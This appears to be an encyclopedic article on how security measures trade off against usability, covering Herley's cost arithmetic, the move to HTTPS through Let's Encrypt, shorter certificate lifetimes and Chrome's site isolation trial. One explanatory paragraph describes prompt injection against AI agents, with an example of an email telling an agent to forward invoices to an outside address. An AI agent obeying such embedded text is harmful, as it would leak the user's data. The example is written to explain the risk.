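# Security measures that removed a usability trade-off in computing history and ones that did not

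## What it means for a security measure to cost usability

A security measure protects a computer system or its data from people who would misuse them. Many measures also make the system slower or harder to use, and researchers in usable security study that effect. Theofanos and Pfleeger, in *Shouldn't All Security Be Usable?*, define usability in the standard way, as the effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction with which particular people can reach particular goals in a particular setting. A usability cost is any reduction in usability that a security measure causes, whether through added time, added effort, lost function or slower performance.

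Engineers long accepted this loss of usability as necessary for security. In *Security Design*, Schneier describes the traditional view that every gain in security makes a system more irritating and less capable, and argues that it has produced systems that are neither usable nor secure. Sasse, Smith and colleagues (2016) reject the trade-off in the title of their paper, *Debunking Security-Usability Tradeoff Myths*. Only some security measures have avoided it in practice. HTTPS, the encrypted version of the protocol that carries web pages, now protects most browsing without visitors having to do anything. Qubes OS, a desktop operating system that splits a person's work among separate virtual machines, is still used mainly by specialists.

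People wanted systems to be both secure and easy to use before computers existed. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs listed requirements for military ciphers, insisting that a system be easy to use and spare its operators mental strain and long sets of rules. Sasse's *Designing for the Human Element in Security* reprints the list.

### Who pays, and whether the cost moved or went away

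End users bear the most visible burden. Sasse divides the burden on an employee into physical and mental workload and interference with the job through failures, delays, and having to restart tasks. In one example, logging in to a laptop took 30 minutes a day and updating passwords took two hours a month. Some effects appear far from the security task, as when staff stop answering email from home or stop taking the company laptop with them.

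Security measures also make work for people other than users. Developers may have to rewrite a program or learn a stricter language. Operators, who run websites and company networks, have to install and maintain the measures and handle support calls. Platform vendors, the firms that make browsers, phones and operating systems, may put years of engineering work into them. Some measures also use extra memory and processor time, so users get slower machines or spend more on hardware.

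Support calls alone can be expensive. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) estimated that if a tenth of the 48 million customers of the US bank Wells Fargo needed a staff member to reset a password, at $10 each, the bank would spend $48 million. Herley put the direct losses from phishing (fake messages and sites that trick people into giving up passwords) at $60 million a year for the entire United States. Herley also noted that people who never fall victim to fraud lose no money but still spend time on security advice.

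A security measure moves a usability cost when someone else takes on the effort, and removes all or most of it when the total effort falls. For example, a thief who steals a service's file of scrambled passwords can test guesses against it at leisure, without the service noticing. One defence is for every user to choose and remember a much stronger password. Another is for the service to store the file so that guessing offline is no easier than guessing at the login page. Herley (2016), in *More is Not the Answer*, points out that the users' total effort grows in direct proportion to the number of users, while the service's effort grows at worst with the logarithm of that number. Going from one billion users to two doubles the users' total effort but barely changes the service's.

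If two billion people each spend five seconds a day typing passwords, they use 1,389 person-years of working time every day, on Herley's count of 2,000 working hours to a year. Moving a task from users to the service can therefore eliminate nearly all of the work. A vendor can also add work for every user by showing everyone a warning to avoid a hard design decision. When users notice nothing, that shows only that they are no longer doing the work, and the service may still be doing it.

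### The basic machinery

The operating system gives each process, or running program, its own region of memory and normally prevents other processes from reading it. On a traditional desktop, though, every program a person starts runs with all of that person's permissions, so a downloaded game can open the same tax records that a spreadsheet program can.

Isolation means keeping programs or data apart so that a compromise of one does not reach the others. A sandbox is a restricted environment for a program, and its policy is the set of rules for what the program may read, change or contact. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a whole computer with its own operating system, so an attacker who takes over everything inside it still has to break out of it. Running the second operating system takes extra memory and processor time. Compartmentalization divides all of a person's computer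 use into isolated areas, such as one each for work, banking and untrusted browsing.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines complete isolation as a separation across which neither information nor control can flow. Almost nobody can work that way. People paste figures from an email into a report and attach the report to another email, so a usable system needs openings, and somebody has to decide where they go. One way to decide is a permission prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse an action before it happens. The paper's glossary describes an earlier form, the "prescript", a rule to follow before gaining access that leaves room for human judgment about whether the access is necessary.

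Cryptography can protect data with a key pair, which consists of a private key that its owner keeps secret and a matching public key that anyone may have. Other people use the public key to encrypt messages that only the private key can open. The owner can also use the private key to sign a document or a login request. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and nobody without the private key can feasibly forge it. The computation takes milliseconds, but it is hard for people to get the right public key and to avoid losing their private one.

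An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account. Its characteristic weakness is prompt injection, in which someone places text in material the agent reads to make it follow their instructions. Suppose a user tells an agent to sort an inbox, and one of the messages contains an instruction to forward recent invoices to a strange address. The model receives both the user's request and the message as text, and may act on both. Since the agent works with the user's own access to mail and files, the damage depends heavily on what else it can reach.

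### Least privilege, the compliance budget and rational refusal

Two of the design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 are central to the trade-off between security and usability. Least privilege means that every program and every user should have only the permissions the job requires. Psychological acceptability means that protection should be easy enough that people routinely apply it correctly, and should match their understanding of what they are protecting. Security courses sometimes teach a stricter version of the second principle, in which protecting a resource should not make it harder to reach.

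Least privilege and psychological acceptability are hard to satisfy together. Least privilege requires somebody to know in detail what each job needs. Programs break if the designers grant too few privileges, but if the designers leave the details to the user, the user faces a stream of questions that makes the system less psychologically acceptable.

For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 people at two companies about why they did or did not follow security rules. They found that the drawbacks and benefits to the individual weighed heavily in the decision, alongside the perceived drawbacks and benefits to the organisation. Their model treats willingness to comply as a limited budget. Each password change, encryption step or software patch draws on it, and once it runs out people refuse to comply or find a way round the rules. Sasse adds that the effort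 people perceive matters more than the time a task takes, and that the load accumulates over tasks. A ten-second step may therefore go unnoticed in one office and lead people to evade the rules in another. Sasse's examples of evasion include gadgets that jiggle the mouse so that the screen never locks. Seventeen interviews are enough to show that employees reason this way, but not to establish where the limit lies. *Confident yet Concerned* (2026) also uses the idea to interpret the attitudes of computing students, who face fewer demands than employees do.

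Herley's 2009 paper took the argument a step further: people who ignore security advice may be making the right decision. Suppose that a fraction *p* of users fall victim to some attack each year and that each victim suffers harm *H*. Advice that lowers the fraction by Δ*p* is worth, on average, Δ*p* × *H* per user per year. Everyone who follows the advice pays for it, victim or not, so it does more good than harm only if

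cost per user < Δ*p* × *H*.

Herley compared the time users would spend checking web addresses for signs of phishing with the time they would lose to phishing. With 0.37% of users falling victim each year and each victim spending ten hours clearing up, the expected loss per user is 0.0037 × 10 × 60 = 2.22 minutes a year. Checking addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, so even if it stopped phishing completely, it would take 164 times as much time as it saved. For 180 million American adults online, with their time valued at twice the minimum wage, clearing up would cost $96 million a year and following the advice $15.9 billion. Perfectly effective advice would break even only if it took each user no more than about 0.36 seconds a day.

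The inputs date from 2009 and are rough, but the result holds even if they are off by a good deal. If each victim lost ten hours, about 61% of users would have to fall for phishing every year before a minute a day spent on the advice saved as much time as it took. A bigger weakness is that the average leaves out the harm to other people when an attacker uses a stolen account against its owner's contacts. It counts only the victim's time, on the grounds that American banks generally refunded the money. It also averages people with almost nothing to lose together with people who could lose a great deal. Herley wrote that much or even most of the advice was beneficial, but objected that the people giving it had treated users' time as worth nothing.

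The inequality also applies to security measures other than advice. When a measure takes none of the user's time, the left side is zero for the user, so even a small reduction in a rare attack satisfies the inequality.

Individuals may not make this calculation themselves. In *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018) gave 150 online workers a simulated bank account that could pay out up to five real dollars. They told each participant the chance of a staged hack (1%, 20% or 50%) and how much entering a texted code at each login would reduce that risk (by 50% or 90%). Of the 125 who finished the first round, 48% made the better choice for themselves, counting the value the researchers put on their time; in a second round, 58% did. In the first round, the share was 63% at the highest risk and 33% at the lowest, where declining the code was always the better choice.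 So people respond to risk and cost but still misjudge them about half the time, even when shown the odds, which real users rarely are. Herley's calculation seems sounder as an account of what advice costs a population than as a description of how a person decides.

### Four questions for any measure

The theory suggests four things to find out about a security measure before calling its usability cost low or high.

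1. Who pays? The number of payers matters as much as the size of each payment. A year's work for a vendor's engineers may be cheaper than a second a day for a billion people.
2. Does the boundary follow a line that ordinary work already respects? A wall between two strangers' bank accounts bothers neither of them, because neither has any reason to move data across it. A wall between one person's mail and the same person's documents cuts through a dozen daily tasks. When employees copy and email restricted documents, as Sasse reports, the boundary probably runs through the middle of their job.
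3. Who writes the policy? Engineers can write one set of rules for everybody if they can state in advance what a program legitimately needs. Often nobody can. Herley gives the example of "suspicious links", which experts tell users to avoid because they have no definition precise enough for software to enforce. Permission prompts make the user the author of the policy, one answer at a time.
4. Is protection on by default? A default is the setting a system has when its user chooses nothing. Herley expects overwhelmed users to do the minimum where a measure is compulsory and to skip it where it is optional. A protection that people must switch on will mostly reach those who already want it. One that is on from the start also reaches people who cannot repair whatever it breaks.

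### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied security measures in very different ways, and a strong result on one of these questions may not answer another. For example, a sandbox may withstand every attack in a laboratory and still have hardly any users.

| Kind of evidence | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Population measurement | The share of traffic, sites or users with a protection | Shows how far a measure spread, with little on why or at what effort |
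| Controlled trial | Differences between randomly assigned groups with and without the measure | Covers only the outcomes and the period that researchers chose |
| Production records | An organisation's own logs of faults, sign-ins or repairs | The organisation selects what to publish, and other things change at the same time |
| User study | What people do, and where they fail, when they attempt a task | Small samples and artificial stakes |
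| Historical record | Releases, flaws, announcements and withdrawals in order | Nobody can rerun events with one cause changed |
| Survey | What people report about themselves | Reports can differ from behaviour |
| Security test | Whether attacks succeed against a given set-up | Covers the attacks tried, and seldom measures the burden on users |

Studies often fit more than one of these categories. The simulated bank experiment assigned participants to conditions at random, as a controlled trial does, but it had the weaknesses of a user study. Redmiles and colleagues caution that people may behave differently with their own accounts, and the participants were younger and better educated than the American population.

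## Traffic and certificate measurements of the move to HTTPS

For more than a decade, Google has published the share of Chrome browsing that takes place over HTTPS, and outside researchers have counted the websites that support it. These measurements show that HTTPS grew from a minority of browsing to nearly all of it, but they are weaker evidence of why it grew.

Felt, Barnes and colleagues write in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* that HTTPS stops anyone on the network between the browser and the site from reading or changing the pages, and lets the browser check that it has reached the site it asked for. That check depends on a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named website. An organisation called a certificate authority signs the certificate after confirming that the applicant controls the name, and browsers accept signatures only from authorities they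 trust. An eavesdropper can often still see the site's name and how much data passes, and HTTPS does not protect against flaws in the site itself.

### What a certificate cost before 2015

Site operators bore the cost of HTTPS, according to *Let's Encrypt*, a 2019 paper by Aas, Barnes and colleagues about the certificate authority they helped to build. In 2015 the five largest authorities that charged for certificates asked an average of $178 a year for a single domain and $766 for a "wildcard" certificate, which covers all of a domain's subdomains. Symantec charged an extra $597 a year for a certificate with a newer type of key. StartCom had offered free certificates to non-commercial sites since 2011, but it charged to cancel them, which caused trouble when the Heartbleed bug forced many sites to cancel theirs at once.

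Certificates also took work to obtain and install. An administrator had to compare authorities, generate a key pair, write a formal request, prove control of the domain, pay, and wait, sometimes for days. They then had to configure the server, which many people did by blindly following a tutorial. Usability studies found that installation alone often took more than an hour, and the whole process had to be repeated every year or so. A 2013 study cited by Aas and colleagues found that only 45% of certificates on HTTPS servers were correctly configured, and about 13% were so badly configured that some visitors could not reach the site. Owners let about 20% of trusted certificates expire, which can cause browsers to show visitors a warning.

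The owner of a small site had little reason to adopt HTTPS. The owner paid the full cost, but much of the benefit went to visitors, because nobody could then watch or tamper with what they read.

### How ACME issues and renews a certificate

Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, opened to the public on 3 December 2015. It issues certificates for free, without any manual steps by its staff or the site's owner. A program on the web server, called a client, communicates with the authority through a protocol named ACME (Automated Certificate Management Environment).

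1. The client registers an account by sending the authority a public key.
2. It sends an order that lists the domain names the certificate should cover.
3. The authority generates a random token and returns it with a list of challenges, any of which would prove control of the name.
4. The client picks a challenge. In the commonest one, it puts the token in a file at a fixed address on the website.
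5. The client reports that the file is ready, and the authority fetches it over the web. A stranger to the site could not have put it there.
6. The client sends a signing request with the public key that the certificate will vouch for.
7. The authority signs the certificate and sends it back.

An ACME client renews a certificate by ordering a new one before the old one expires, through the same procedure it uses for a first order, so later renewals take no more human effort than the first.

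| Task | Before 2015 | With an ACME client |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and paying | Compare authorities; pay $69 to $399 a year for one domain at the largest | No payment to Let's Encrypt |
| Proving control of the name | Follow the authority's instructions by hand | Client answers a challenge |
| Installing | Edit the server's configuration | Some clients edit and test it |
| Renewing | Repeat everything about once a year | Client repeats the order on a schedule |
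| Noticing a failed renewal | Owner | Still the owner, or the hosting company |

Installing certificates was harder to automate than issuing them. Certbot, a client from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, rewrites the configuration files of common web servers and undoes its changes if a test fails, but Aas and colleagues concede that it cannot guarantee every change works as intended. Automation also created a security hole, because one early challenge relied on hosting companies to stop customers from uploading certificates for other people's domains. In 2018 the researcher Franz Rosén showed that many companies did not, and Let's Encrypt disabled the challenge and later replaced it.

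Let's Encrypt took on some work, but far less than it saved site owners. Its parent organisation spent about $3 million in 2018 and had 13 full-time staff in May 2019. Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates by January 2019. Even if the organisation had spent $3 million in each of the first three years, it would have spent less than two cents per certificate, not counting donated services.

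### How much of the web moved

HTTPS accounted for 30–45% of Chrome navigations in 2015, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). Aas and colleagues give 72–95% for 2019, also from Chrome. The share reached 95–99% around 2020 and has hardly moved since. The ranges are wide partly because usage differs by operating system.

These figures come from telemetry, the usage statistics that browsers send back to their makers. Under the strictest count, the browser records whether each page used HTTP or HTTPS when it finished loading. Felt and colleagues show how much the result depends on browsing habits unrelated to security. Suppose Alice and Bob each search on Google, an HTTPS site, and read the same nine HTTP pages. Alice opens each result in a new tab, so one of her ten page loads is HTTPS. Bob returns to the results page between articles, so half of his page loads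 are HTTPS. Browsers can also count moves within a single page, such as clicking around Facebook, or measure how long each page is in front of the user. For Chrome on Windows in the United States in one week of February 2017, HTTPS's share was 63% by the strict count, 77% with in-page moves included and 76% by time.

All of these measures leave out phone apps, where many people read their mail and social media. A page-load count can also miss an unencrypted first request that a site immediately redirects to HTTPS, although an attacker can hijack the visit through that one request. The biggest distortion is towards large sites, because a few of them receive so much of the traffic.

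Scans of websites correct for that by giving each site equal weight, and in February 2017 they showed much lower adoption. Felt and colleagues found HTTPS available on 87% of the 100 most popular sites but on only 40% of roughly the top million, and only 10% of the million sent visitors to it by default. Among 101 million servers found by scanning internet addresses, 10% supported it. Most small sites therefore did not offer HTTPS, even though most desktop browsing already used it. But scans give too much weight to hobby machines and abandoned sites that hardly anyone visits. A third method measures network traffic. On one link in Japan, HTTPS rose from about 20% of web traffic in January 2014 to about 40% in January 2017, but a single link reflects local habits, and video can dominate the total when researchers count bytes.

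A certificate authority's share of certificates can be very different from its share of traffic. In January 2019 Let's Encrypt had issued 57% of the unexpired certificates in public logs, but its certificates protected only 3.6% of the full connections made by users of Firefox's test version. Its customers were mostly small sites, and some were not websites. The logs included 875,000 names under a single domain that a maker of internet-connected devices used for its products.

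HTTPS use varied widely between countries in 2017. On the strict count for Chrome on Windows, HTTPS made up 63% of page loads in the United States, 58% in India and 56% in Germany, but 36% in Japan and 29% in South Korea. Felt and colleagues had expected emerging markets to lag but found no sign of it. They also could not explain the low East Asian figures by a lack of HTTPS support on popular sites, since 75% of South Korea's top 100 sites supported it, close to the share in several countries with much higher usage. They suggested this might be because people spend most of their time on the first few sites in any ranking. Thompson and colleagues break down their 2025 figures by operating system, not country, so the figures do not show whether the gap between countries has closed.

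### Pressure from browsers and search

While certificates got cheaper, browser makers and Google made plain HTTP less attractive. Google began to use HTTPS as what it called "a very lightweight signal" in search rankings. Browsers restricted certain new features to HTTPS, including service workers, which are scripts that can keep a site working offline. In early 2017 Firefox and Chrome started warning people who were about to type passwords or card numbers into HTTP pages, and Chrome later marked HTTP pages in general as "Not Secure".

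Because such labels don't interrupt users, they are weak warnings. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that people overlook them and that they never appear during a brief redirect. They also appear only after the browser has sent data over the unencrypted connection.

Chrome now asks users whether to continue or go back before it opens a public site that does not support HTTPS. Google introduced this warning as an option in 2022, turned it on in 2026 for users of Chrome's Enhanced Protection mode, and made it the default for everyone that October. Pogorelec (2026), in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*, reports that Chrome does not ask again about a site unless the user has stayed away from it for at least two weeks.

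In a 2025 trial on a small percentage of users, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week and the user at the 95th percentile saw fewer than three. Warnings were even less frequent in data from the early rollout in 2026, when nearly 95% of desktop users saw none in a given week and less than 1% saw three or more. These counts, which come from Google, measure how often users were interrupted. They treat a user who clicks "Continue to site" the same as one who turns back, so they don't measure how many people the warning protected.

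The measurements show why Google waited. A warning on every HTTP page in 2015 would have interrupted more than half of all page loads, and people would have learned to dismiss it. The prompt is tolerable because site owners had already completed most of the move to HTTPS.

### How much credit each cause deserves

The evidence on the effect of free certificates comes from timing, comparison with earlier schemes, and records of who adopted what, because nobody ran a trial in which some sites could get free certificates and others could not.

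Let's Encrypt cannot be the sole cause of the move to HTTPS, because a study that Felt and colleagues cite found that the number of top-million sites with certificates grew by 23% between 2012 and 2013, well before Let's Encrypt opened. But the failures of earlier schemes suggest that it mattered a great deal. StartCom offered free certificates for some sites, but not full automation. DANE, published in 2012, let site owners vouch for their keys through the domain name system, but no major browser supported it, so almost no sites used it. Let's Encrypt avoided this problem by getting an established authority to vouch for its certificates, so they worked in nearly every browser from the first day.

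Aas and colleagues argue that price and automation cannot be separated. An authority can give certificates away only if no employee has to handle them. Automation is much less useful if renewal stops when a credit card expires, or if a hosting company has to buy a certificate for each of several million customers. If they are right, the growth cannot be divided into a share due to price and a share due to automation.

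Let's Encrypt directly accounted for less than three-quarters of the move to HTTPS among established sites, and other certificate authorities accounted for the rest. Aas and colleagues followed about 141,000 domains that stayed in the top million from 2015 to January 2019. The number without HTTPS fell by 41,780, from 62,142 to 20,362. Let's Encrypt served 30,229 of the domains at the end, which would be about 72% of the gain if all of them had been new to HTTPS. Its actual share was lower because many had switched from a competitor. This group leaves out the small and short-lived sites where Let's Encrypt was strongest.

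Hosting companies account for a large part of that long tail. Unified Layer alone hosted 27% of the reachable names on Let's Encrypt certificates. A plug-in for cPanel, a control panel common among hosting companies, requested certificates for about half of all domains that had one. Still, the largest companies that automatically gave certificates to every customer hosted only 34% of the reachable names. These companies made the decision for their customers, most of whom probably did not know there was a decision to make.

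Felt and colleagues attribute the growth of HTTPS among top sites to public demand and the wish for features that require it, and its growth among small sites to Let's Encrypt and publishing platforms. This is the judgement of people at Google, Mozilla and Cisco who had worked on the effort, but the distribution of certificates is consistent with it. Let's Encrypt supplied certificates to 5% of HTTPS sites in the top thousand and 35% in the top million.

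The effect of browser pressure is the hardest to isolate because browsers applied it to all sites at once. Some public sites stayed on HTTP during the plateau since 2020, even though certificates were free throughout. Thompson and colleagues contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP navigations and found that for many of them, switching was not especially hard but had not received attention. Free certificates were not enough for these companies, and a warning that visitors cannot miss may work better.

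### Why manual renewal stops being practical

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities and browser makers, sets the maximum lifetime of a certificate. In April 2025 it approved *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), which cuts that maximum from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. Twenty-five certificate authorities voted for the ballot, none against, and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted in favour. Website operators, who must renew the certificates, have no voting category of their own.

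The ballot's case for shorter lifetimes is that a certificate records who controlled a name on the day of issue, and that record becomes outdated when domains change hands or keys leak. An authority can revoke a certificate early, but browsers do not reliably check for revocation, and expiry does not depend on that check.

*SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) gives the dates, and the CA/Browser Forum (2026) confirmed in July that the schedule is in force. The table adds two calculated renewal counts. The first is the minimum, if every certificate runs to its last day. The second assumes the owner renews after two-thirds of the lifetime to leave time for repairs. The last column gives the total work for the minimum count, assuming one hour per renewal.

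| Certificates issued | Maximum lifetime | Fewest renewals a year | Renewals at two-thirds of lifetime | Yearly hours for 100 certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 0.9 | 1.4 | 92 |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 1.8 | 2.7 | 183 |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 3.7 | 5.5 | 365 |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 7.8 | 11.6 | 777 |

An organisation with 100 certificates therefore goes from about two weeks of work a year to nearly five months. An experienced administrator would need less than an hour per renewal, but even at ten minutes each, the renewals would take about 130 hours a year. By 2029, certificate authorities will also have to recheck control of a domain if their last check is more than ten days old, so almost every renewal will require new proof of control.

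Forgetting a renewal becomes a bigger problem than the hours spent on renewals. If somebody misses one renewal in twenty, the chance of an expired certificate during the year is 5% with one renewal a year and 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, with eight. Practice might lower the error rate, but the rate would have to fall roughly eightfold to keep the yearly risk at 5%.

Let's Encrypt chose 90-day certificates at the start partly to push site owners towards automation. In January 2019, 2.2% of top-million sites using its certificates were serving expired ones, against 3.9% of all HTTPS sites, even though its certificates ran out much sooner. It is now shortening certificate lifetimes further than the rules require. Let's Encrypt's *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026) sets 64 days as the default from 10 February 2027, and its *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* (2025) sets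 45 days from February 2028.

Some automation will break too. A script that renews every 80 days works with a 90-day certificate but fails with a 64-day one. A script that renews every 60 days will still work after the first change, with four days to spare, but will fail after the second. Let's Encrypt therefore advises owners to use a client that gets the renewal time from the authority or, failing that, to renew about two-thirds of the way through the certificate's lifetime.

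### The P-256 deadline as a test of automation

On 3 December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that the browser would stop trusting certificate authority keys of a widely used type, P-256, from 15 March 2027. That left 102 days to replace a large group of certificates. The day before the announcement, US security agencies had warned of new findings that affect cryptography in use, without naming an algorithm.

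A browser checks a chain of signatures. A root certificate that ships with the browser signs an intermediate certificate, which signs the website's certificate. If the root or intermediate certificate has a P-256 key, Chrome will reject the chain and show a full-page warning in front of the site. For now, Chrome does not apply this test to the website's own key.

Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, calculated that about 23% of unexpired certificates depend on a P-256 authority key; Chrome's figure is about 25%. Nearly all of them will expire before the deadline. A 90-day certificate issued on the day of the notice expires on 3 March, and its replacement can come from a different chain without the owner doing anything. The exceptions are longer certificates, whose owners have to arrange a replacement early. A 398-day certificate bought just before the limit changed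 in March 2026 lasts until mid-April 2027, and a 200-day certificate issued on the day of the notice lasts until June. If most of the web had still used yearly certificates, millions of owners would have had to arrange early replacements.

The effort therefore shifts to a few authorities. Eight of the 43 owners of authorities in Chrome's programme have P-256 keys, and three of the eight account for almost all the affected certificates. Google Trust Services, Google's own authority, issued the largest share. All nine of its elliptic-curve intermediates use P-256, so it has no larger-curve chain ready to switch to. Let's Encrypt is unaffected because it had chosen a larger curve. Hurst, who founded Google Trust Services, defends its original choice of P-256, arguing that the signatures are smaller and quicker to check, which made pages load faster.

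The deadline is still three months away, and Hurst expects most sites to change over at an ordinary renewal. This forecast is fairly safe for the sites because it is based on known expiry dates. It is less certain that every authority will finish its own preparations in time.

### Costs that remain

Home routers and office intranets are the largest remaining source of unencrypted navigations in Chrome. Many routers use the address 192.168.0.1, which no public authority can certify because it has no single owner. Linux users visit such addresses unusually often. In 2025 they made 84% of their navigations over HTTPS, but nearly 97% when Thompson and colleagues counted only public sites. Chrome's new default exempts local addresses, on the reasoning that an attacker would have to be on the same network. Some manufacturers avoid the problem by giving each device its own public name. AVM, a German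 maker of home routers, does this and has the device fetch a Let's Encrypt certificate for that name.

Older equipment often cannot run an automatic renewal client. *The HTTPS padlock is about to need renewing eight times a year* (Heaton, 2026) names three places where somebody has been renewing certificates by hand, perhaps without thinking of it as a routine: the login page of an office phone system, the management screen of a factory machine and the connection from a payment terminal. Heaton, who works for a consultancy, gives examples but no count, so the scale of the problem is unclear. Let's Encrypt reports that even on modern systems, many users find proving control of the domain the hardest part of automation, because the client needs live access to the web server or the domain's records. It has been working on a method that would let the owner set one record and leave it there.

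Sites that renew their certificates automatically also depend heavily on the authorities that issue them. One intermediate at Google Trust Services issued 65% of the certificates that the P-256 rule affects, or about 15% of all unexpired certificates. Shorter lifetimes leave less time to recover from an outage. A site that renews two-thirds of the way through a certificate's lifetime has 30 days left on a 90-day certificate and 15 days on a 45-day one. A careful authority also does not protect its customers from a careless one. Aas and colleagues note that certificates are only as secure as the weakest authority, and that Let's Encrypt has had only an indirect effect on that security.

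Criminals can get free certificates on the same terms as everyone else. Let's Encrypt automatically checks only that an applicant controls a domain name, so someone who registers a name resembling a bank's can get a certificate for it. The browser then has a private, correctly authenticated connection to a fake bank. Certificate authorities have long sold certificates with stricter checks on the business behind a site, but researchers found that users did not notice or understand the difference. The main browsers have since dropped the special markings for these certificates or announced that they would. Aas and colleagues list phishing among the problems that Let's Encrypt has not solved. Users still have to check that the address is the right one, a task that Herley calculated would take up far more of their time than phishing did.

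## A controlled trial of site isolation on Chrome users

HTTPS protects a page on its way to the browser. Once there, the page shares the computer's memory with other open pages, some of which may be hostile. In 2018 Google changed Chrome to run pages from different websites in separate processes, a design it called site isolation. It then compared users who had the change with users who did not, a comparison nobody could make for HTTPS. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019), written by Google engineers who worked on the design, reports the results. Both groups used the same version of Chrome during the same two weeks, so a difference between them is good evidence of isolation's drawbacks.

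### Origins, sites and the same-origin policy

An origin is a web address's scheme, host and port. In https://mail.example.com:8000, the scheme is https, the host is mail.example.com and the port is 8000. The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops a page from one origin reading data from another. Without it, a recipe page could read the webmail open in the next tab. A site is broader than an origin and consists of the scheme and the registered domain. Pages at mail.example.com and calendar.example.com have different origins but belong to the same site, https://example.com.

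The policy enforces a separation that already exists in ordinary browsing. A recipe page has no legitimate reason to read anyone's mail, although an AI agent that acts across sites may need to read both the page and the mail.

Chrome had long run web pages in sandboxed "renderer" processes, which turn a site's code into a visible page and have little access to the rest of the computer. A more privileged "browser" process handles files, saved passwords and the network. This protected the computer from web pages but did much less to protect pages from each other, because one renderer could hold several sites at once and the code that enforced the same-origin policy ran inside it. An attacker who found a bug in the renderer could switch the policy off. Such bugs were common. *Site Isolation*, a page from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, counts 5 to 15 potentially exploitable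 ones in each version from 69 to 73.

### How Spectre read other sites' data

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks on the processor that works even if the browser has no bugs. To save time, a processor predicts which way a program will go and runs ahead on that prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results but leaves traces.

*SoK* (2021), a survey of software defences against Spectre, illustrates the attack with a program that holds a list of 100 items and checks that any requested item number is below 100. An attack on that check goes like this:

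1. The attacker's code asks for valid items many times, and the processor learns to predict that the check will pass.
2. The code asks for item 99,999. The processor runs ahead before the check has finished and reads memory far outside the list, where another site's data may be.
3. Still running ahead, the code uses the secret value to choose which of its own memory locations to load. The processor copies that location into its cache, a small and very fast store.
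4. The check fails and the processor discards the result, but the copy stays in the cache.
5. The code times how long each of its locations takes to read. The fast one reveals the secret value.

*Spectre Attacks* (2018) describes a JavaScript program on a web page that read data from the memory of the browser process running it. Browser makers cannot prevent this by patching the same-origin policy, because the processor reads the data before any check takes effect. Chrome's developers instead assumed that a page can read everything in its own process, and kept other sites' data out of that process.

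### One process per site

With site isolation, Chrome locks each renderer process to a single site. When a tab moves from one site to another, the browser process replaces the renderer.

Frames, which are pages embedded in other pages, are harder to handle. An online shop might use them for an advertisement and a payment form. Under the old design, the shop's page and both frames ran in one renderer. Each now runs in its own renderer, and Chrome combines the results into one picture. Each renderer keeps a placeholder for every frame that runs elsewhere, and the browser process passes messages between the renderers. Engineers had to rework almost every feature that deals with a whole page. When a user searches a page for a word, for example, the browser process now has to collect matches from several renderers without revealing to one site whether the word appears in another site's frame.

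Separate processes would achieve little if a page could load another site's data into its own process. Pages have always been able to load images and scripts from any site, so a hostile page could request a file of bank records as if it were an image. No image would appear, but the records would already be in the hostile page's process, where a Spectre attack could read them. Chrome therefore uses Cross-Origin Read Blocking to filter responses before they reach the page's process. It withholds other sites' HTML, XML and JSON (the last two are common formats for sending data) unless the server has given permission.

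The browser process also checks each renderer's requests. If a renderer locked to one site requests another site's cookies or passwords, the browser process blocks the request and can shut the renderer down.

Site isolation doesn't require users to decide anything. The same-origin policy had already settled what each origin may read, so Chrome's engineers could enforce one set of rules for everybody. The engineers did the work instead, which Reis and colleagues put at five years, around 350 contributors and about 450,000 lines of code added or changed.

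### The October 2018 trial

In mid-2018, Google turned site isolation on for 99% of desktop users and kept it off for the other 1% as a control group, according to gHacks' *Enable Site Isolation in Chrome for Android*. Reis and colleagues compared equal-sized groups with and without it over the two weeks from 1 October. The data came from people using Chrome 69 on Windows who had left usage reporting on.

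The table gives the main results. The median is the middle of the recorded values, and the 99th percentile is the level that only 1% of values exceed. "First content" is the time from the start of a navigation until text or an image appears.

| Measure | Point in the range | Without isolation | With isolation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renderer processes | Median | 4.4 | 6.2 | +43.5% |
| Renderer processes | 99th percentile | 35.0 | 52.7 | +50.6% |
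| Total memory | Median | 610 MB | 685 MB | +12.3% |
| Total memory | 75th percentile | 1,118 MB | 1,241 MB | +11.0% |
| Total memory | 99th percentile | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB | +8.6% |
| First content, all navigations | 25th percentile | 457 ms | 467 ms | +2.25% |
| First content, all navigations | 99th percentile | 14.6 s | 14.8 s | +1.58% |
| First content, back and forward | 25th percentile | 177 ms | 227 ms | +28.3% |
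| First content, back and forward | 99th percentile | 4,637 ms | 4,952 ms | +6.8% |
| Response to mouse scrolling | 99th percentile | 228.8 ms | 248.6 ms | +8.6% |

(Some of the percentages differ slightly from what the rounded figures give.)

Median memory use rose from 610 MB to 685 MB, an increase of 75 MB, or about 12.3%. If the 1.8 added processes had each used 87.2 MB, as the median renderer did before isolation, memory would have risen by about 157 MB, twice the actual increase. This estimate is rough, since the medians do not all describe the same user. The actual increase was smaller because isolation mostly divides existing work among more processes, and the median renderer shrank to 42.3 MB.

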